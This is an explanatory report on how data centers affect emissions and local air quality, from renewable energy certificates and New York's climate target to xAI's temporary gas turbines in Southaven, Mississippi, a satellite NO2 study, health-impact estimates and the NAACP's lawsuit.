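Large technology companies often match their electricity use with renewable energy certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour from a wind farm or other renewable source. In Naden's example, a company in PJM uses 100 gigawatt-hours and buys certificates for 50, so it reports emissions only for the other 50, or about 18,000 metric tons at the average grid rate.

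If the wind farm already existed and would have run anyway, buying its certificate changes who gets credit for the clean power but doesn't reduce emissions. Suppose a region generates 100 terawatt-hours and emits 40 million tons, or 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. If companies claim 20 terawatt-hours of its clean power, the remaining customers are left with 80 terawatt-hours and the same 40 million tons, so their rate rises to 0.5 tons per megawatt-hour. Center for Resource Solutions' *Residual Mix Emissions Rate Tables* uses this kind of subtraction to keep two customers from counting the same clean power.

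A contract that gets a new plant built is much better, though its effect depends on when and where the plant runs. A solar farm that displaces coal avoids more than twice as much carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour as one that displaces gas, while one that adds to a midday surplus may avoid almost none. A data center that buys enough solar power to match its annual use still draws on other plants all night.

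### Do data centers pay for new clean power?

Supporters of data centers argue, with some justification, that operators' renewable energy purchases help get new wind farms built. Guidi and colleagues note that some of the largest operators are among the biggest private buyers of renewable energy. A 15-year contract with a company that reliably pays its bills makes it much easier for a developer to borrow money for a wind farm, and some wind farms would not exist without such a contract.

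But the purchases haven't kept pace with the industry's growth. According to *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling*, data center companies' reported emissions from purchased electricity were growing by 15% to 20% a year. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects renewables to provide about 45% of the added supply for data centers worldwide through 2035, while gas generation for them grows by 220 to 285 terawatt-hours.

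Few local governments ask the questions that would fairly test a developer's promise of clean power: whether the plant is new, whether it's on the same grid as the data center, and how much it produces in the hours when the data center needs power.

### Flexible data centers can be cheaper but dirtier

Data centers that can postpone some of their work could help the grid when power supply is tightest, but that doesn't necessarily reduce emissions. Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in the working paper *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, modeled the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the West, and found that flexibility lowered the cost of running the power system in every case. Its effect on emissions varied with the region's power plants. In regions with plenty of wind and solar, data centers could shift work to hours when those plants would otherwise have power to spare, but elsewhere the shift let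 coal and other plants that run around the clock generate more.

For example, moving 100 megawatt-hours of computing from an evening when a gas plant would supply the power to a night when a coal plant would supply it would add about 61 tons of carbon dioxide. Moving it to a sunny afternoon with surplus solar power would avoid about 44 tons.

Johnson and colleagues similarly found that relying on flexible demand and existing plants cost the power system less than building new plants, but led to higher emissions. Their comparison left out the cost and emissions of data centers' own backup power.

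### What a data center does to New York's target

Climate targets seem to have played a smaller part in the moratoriums than power bills did. Montgomery County, Maryland, has a nonbinding goal in a county plan to eliminate its greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. One sponsor of its moratorium spoke in general terms of protecting the environment. New York has a climate law, but the reported reasons for Governor Hochul's order have more to do with the long queue of data centers waiting for power.

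New York's climate law, as passed in 2019, required 70% of the state's electricity to come from renewable sources by 2030 and all of it to come from zero-emission sources by 2040. The state uses roughly 150 terawatt-hours a year, so reaching 70% would take about 105 terawatt-hours of renewable power a year.

If developers built a quarter of the 12 gigawatts of data centers in the state's queue, and these ran constantly, they would use another 26 terawatt-hours a year. The same 105 terawatt-hours of renewable power would then cover only 60% of the total, and New York would need about 18 terawatt-hours more to get back to 70%. If gas plants supplied the data centers instead, the plants would emit about 11 million tons a year. The state's 2030 limit for its whole economy was about 246 million tons.

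New York officials had already said in 2024 that they expected the state to miss its 2030 electricity target, so data centers aren't the main reason it is behind, though they make it harder to catch up.

A moratorium can protect New York's climate target without helping the climate. Carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is released, so if a developer moves a data center from New York to a state that would supply it with coal power, New York's figures improve while total emissions rise. Noise is different because a town can avoid it by keeping the data center out.

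### What diesel generators and gas turbines emit

Diesel generators and gas turbines both emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which irritates the lungs and can worsen asthma. Nitrogen oxides also react in the air to form ozone and fine particles, which can travel hundreds of miles and raise the risk of heart and lung disease. Diesel exhaust also contains soot, and gas turbines emit carbon monoxide and small amounts of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

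A diesel generator is far dirtier than a gas turbine per unit of electricity, but it seldom runs. The emission factors in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* work out to about 15 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour for a diesel engine without pollution controls. According to Qiang and colleagues, turbines without a catalyst at xAI's Southaven site emit about 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour, and those with one emit about 0.04.

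| Equipment supplying 100 megawatts | Hours a year | Metric tons of nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators without controls | 20 | 30 |
| Gas turbines with a catalyst | 8,760 | 35 |
| Gas turbines without a catalyst | 8,760 | 403 |

So running diesel generators for 20 hours could produce nearly as much nitrogen oxide as running well-controlled turbines for a full year. New diesel engines emit less than the uncontrolled rate, and some have catalysts. But the comparison is a reason for caution about plans to switch data centers to their generators whenever the grid is short of power. Shortages often come on hot, still afternoons, when ozone is already high.

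The system, called selective catalytic reduction (SCR), sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, where the nitrogen oxides turn into nitrogen and water. A little ammonia escapes and can form particles, so permits often limit ammonia emissions too.

### How xAI got its turbines running without permits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has tested how far a data center can go with temporary power. It ran gas turbines at its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, for about a year before it got a permit. The 2025 permit covers 15 turbines and requires SCR on all of them.

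For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, the company put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The first arrived in August 2025. Qiang and colleagues report that by July 2026 the turbines had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, three times the projected demand of Project Tango. Mississippi's regulators let them run as "mobile" sources, which are exempt from the permits and emission limits that apply to power plants, on condition that each stayed less than 12 months.

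The turbines sit on trailers, but the site will have had them for nearly two years when their current authorizations run out, and the company that leases them to xAI has a seven-year contract to supply the data center. xAI is also building a permanent gas plant there, and the plant's March 2026 permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous emissions monitoring. Neither requirement applies to the temporary turbines, though 14 of them have SCR.

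A state order issued in July and amended in September bars new temporary turbines and sets removal dates for the existing ones. The dates mostly follow the order in which the turbines arrived, so the cleaner ones have to go first. Authorization for all the turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions, ends in December 2026. Most of the others can stay until dates between March and July 2027.

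### What the satellites measured

Qiang and colleagues looked for NO2 around the turbines using two satellite instruments, one of which, TEMPO, takes readings every daylight hour. They compared NO2 levels within 5 kilometers of the site with levels in similar places 10 to 20 kilometers away, then compared that difference in 2026 with the difference on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025.

From April to July, NO2 near the turbines rose by about 49% of its earlier average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 74%. The rise was more than twice as large in August and September. The second instrument, TROPOMI, also showed a clear increase. None of 656 urban locations nationwide had such an unusual change in any year since 2020.

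The turbines are very likely the cause. NO2 rose as the company added turbines. It spread downwind and was highest near the site when the wind was weak. Two nearby gas plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. Construction doesn't explain the rise either, because the researchers found no increase during the building work before the turbines arrived, or at a large data center under construction in Louisiana.

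About 116,000 people live in what the researchers call the hotspot, and two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, whose regulators had no say over the turbines. Three-quarters of the residents are Black. The researchers based the hotspot's boundary on a level of NO2 increase they chose, not a safety limit, so the air inside it isn't necessarily over the legal limit or dangerous to breathe.

Satellite readings can't settle that question because they measure NO2 in a whole column of air rather than at the height where people breathe. These readings were also taken between noon and 4 p.m., and pollution near the ground can be worse at night, when the air mixes less. The two nearest official NO2 monitors are 25 and 28 kilometers away, outside the hotspot, and federal records through May show no 2026 data from the one in Tennessee. A few ground monitors in southern Memphis would show what residents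 are breathing.

### Where the estimate of four deaths a year comes from

Qiang and colleagues' main estimate is that nitrogen oxide from the turbines causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Nobody has counted actual deaths from the turbines. The researchers estimated the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions, used a computer model to work out how much turns into fine particles and where the particles go, and then applied research on how such particles affect death rates.

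| Assumptions | Premature deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with hot exhaust rising before it spreads | 4.4 |
| Same model, with exhaust released at ground level | 5.4 |
| A different air quality model, with ground-level release | 6.0 |
| Main model, with a more recent study of death rates | 8.5 |

The choice of health study affects the estimated number of deaths more than the choice of air model does. The emissions are uncertain too, because the company doesn't publish hourly figures. The main estimate assumes 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 1,900 metric tons a year. Gas deliveries to the site later in the summer suggest between 181 and 309 kilograms an hour. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, that range alone would give 3.7 to 6.3 deaths.

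All these figures count only the harm from particles that form from nitrogen oxides. They leave out ozone, soot emitted by the turbines, and the direct effects of breathing NO2, such as childhood asthma, which would fall mostly on people living nearby. Half of the modeled deaths occur more than about 150 kilometers away, because the particles take hours to form. The estimate of 4.4 deaths is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the turbines' neighbors, though residents and reporters may read it that way.

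Grid power, the alternative to the turbines, also causes deaths. Per megawatt-hour, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much modeled damage as those from the regional grid. But the totals are about equal once sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because some of the grid's power still comes from coal. Moving the data center to grid power would spare southern Memphis the turbines' pollution but add pollution elsewhere. Putting SCR on every turbine would do more good, cutting the modeled deaths by 88%.

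Whether SCR is worth the money depends on how long a turbine runs and whose health regulators count. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the health benefits of SCR on a new turbine take 9 to 10 years to cover its cost and reach about one and a half times the cost over 30 years. If Mississippi counted only its own residents, the benefits would never reach a third of the cost, since more than 80% of the deaths occur in other states. A regulator who considers only one state and one 12-month stay will therefore always find that SCR costs too much, even if the turbine later runs at other sites for decades. The researchers propose attaching the emission standard to the turbine, wherever it goes.

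### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in federal court in April 2026, alleging that the company needed Clean Air Act permits for 27 turbines. It asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). By June, the NAACP put the number of turbines at 57, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit*.

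The pollution figures in the case differ from the researchers' because they count potential emissions, meaning what equipment could release under its permitted or physical limits. Potential emissions determine whether a site needs a major permit. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, says the first 27 turbines had the potential to emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a later allegation of over 5,000 tons. The health study's 1,900 metric tons is an estimate of what the turbines actually released.

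xAI argued that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf and that states have the main responsibility for enforcing air standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June, citing national security, because the US military uses the company's Grok model. In October it went further and filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the lawsuit (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, describes the filing). Earthjustice reports that the judge threw out a Justice Department attempt to block the case on October 20.

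On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the court confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. The judge also wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to a CNBC report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). That conclusion rejects the state's reason for letting the turbines run without permits. The decision is not a final ruling that xAI broke the law, and the court has not ordered the company to shut down the turbines or pay a penalty.

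Satellite measurements will provide another test if the turbines without SCR leave on schedule by July 2027. NO2 around Southaven should then fall well below its level in the same months of 2026. If it doesn't, the researchers have either blamed the wrong machines or missed another source.
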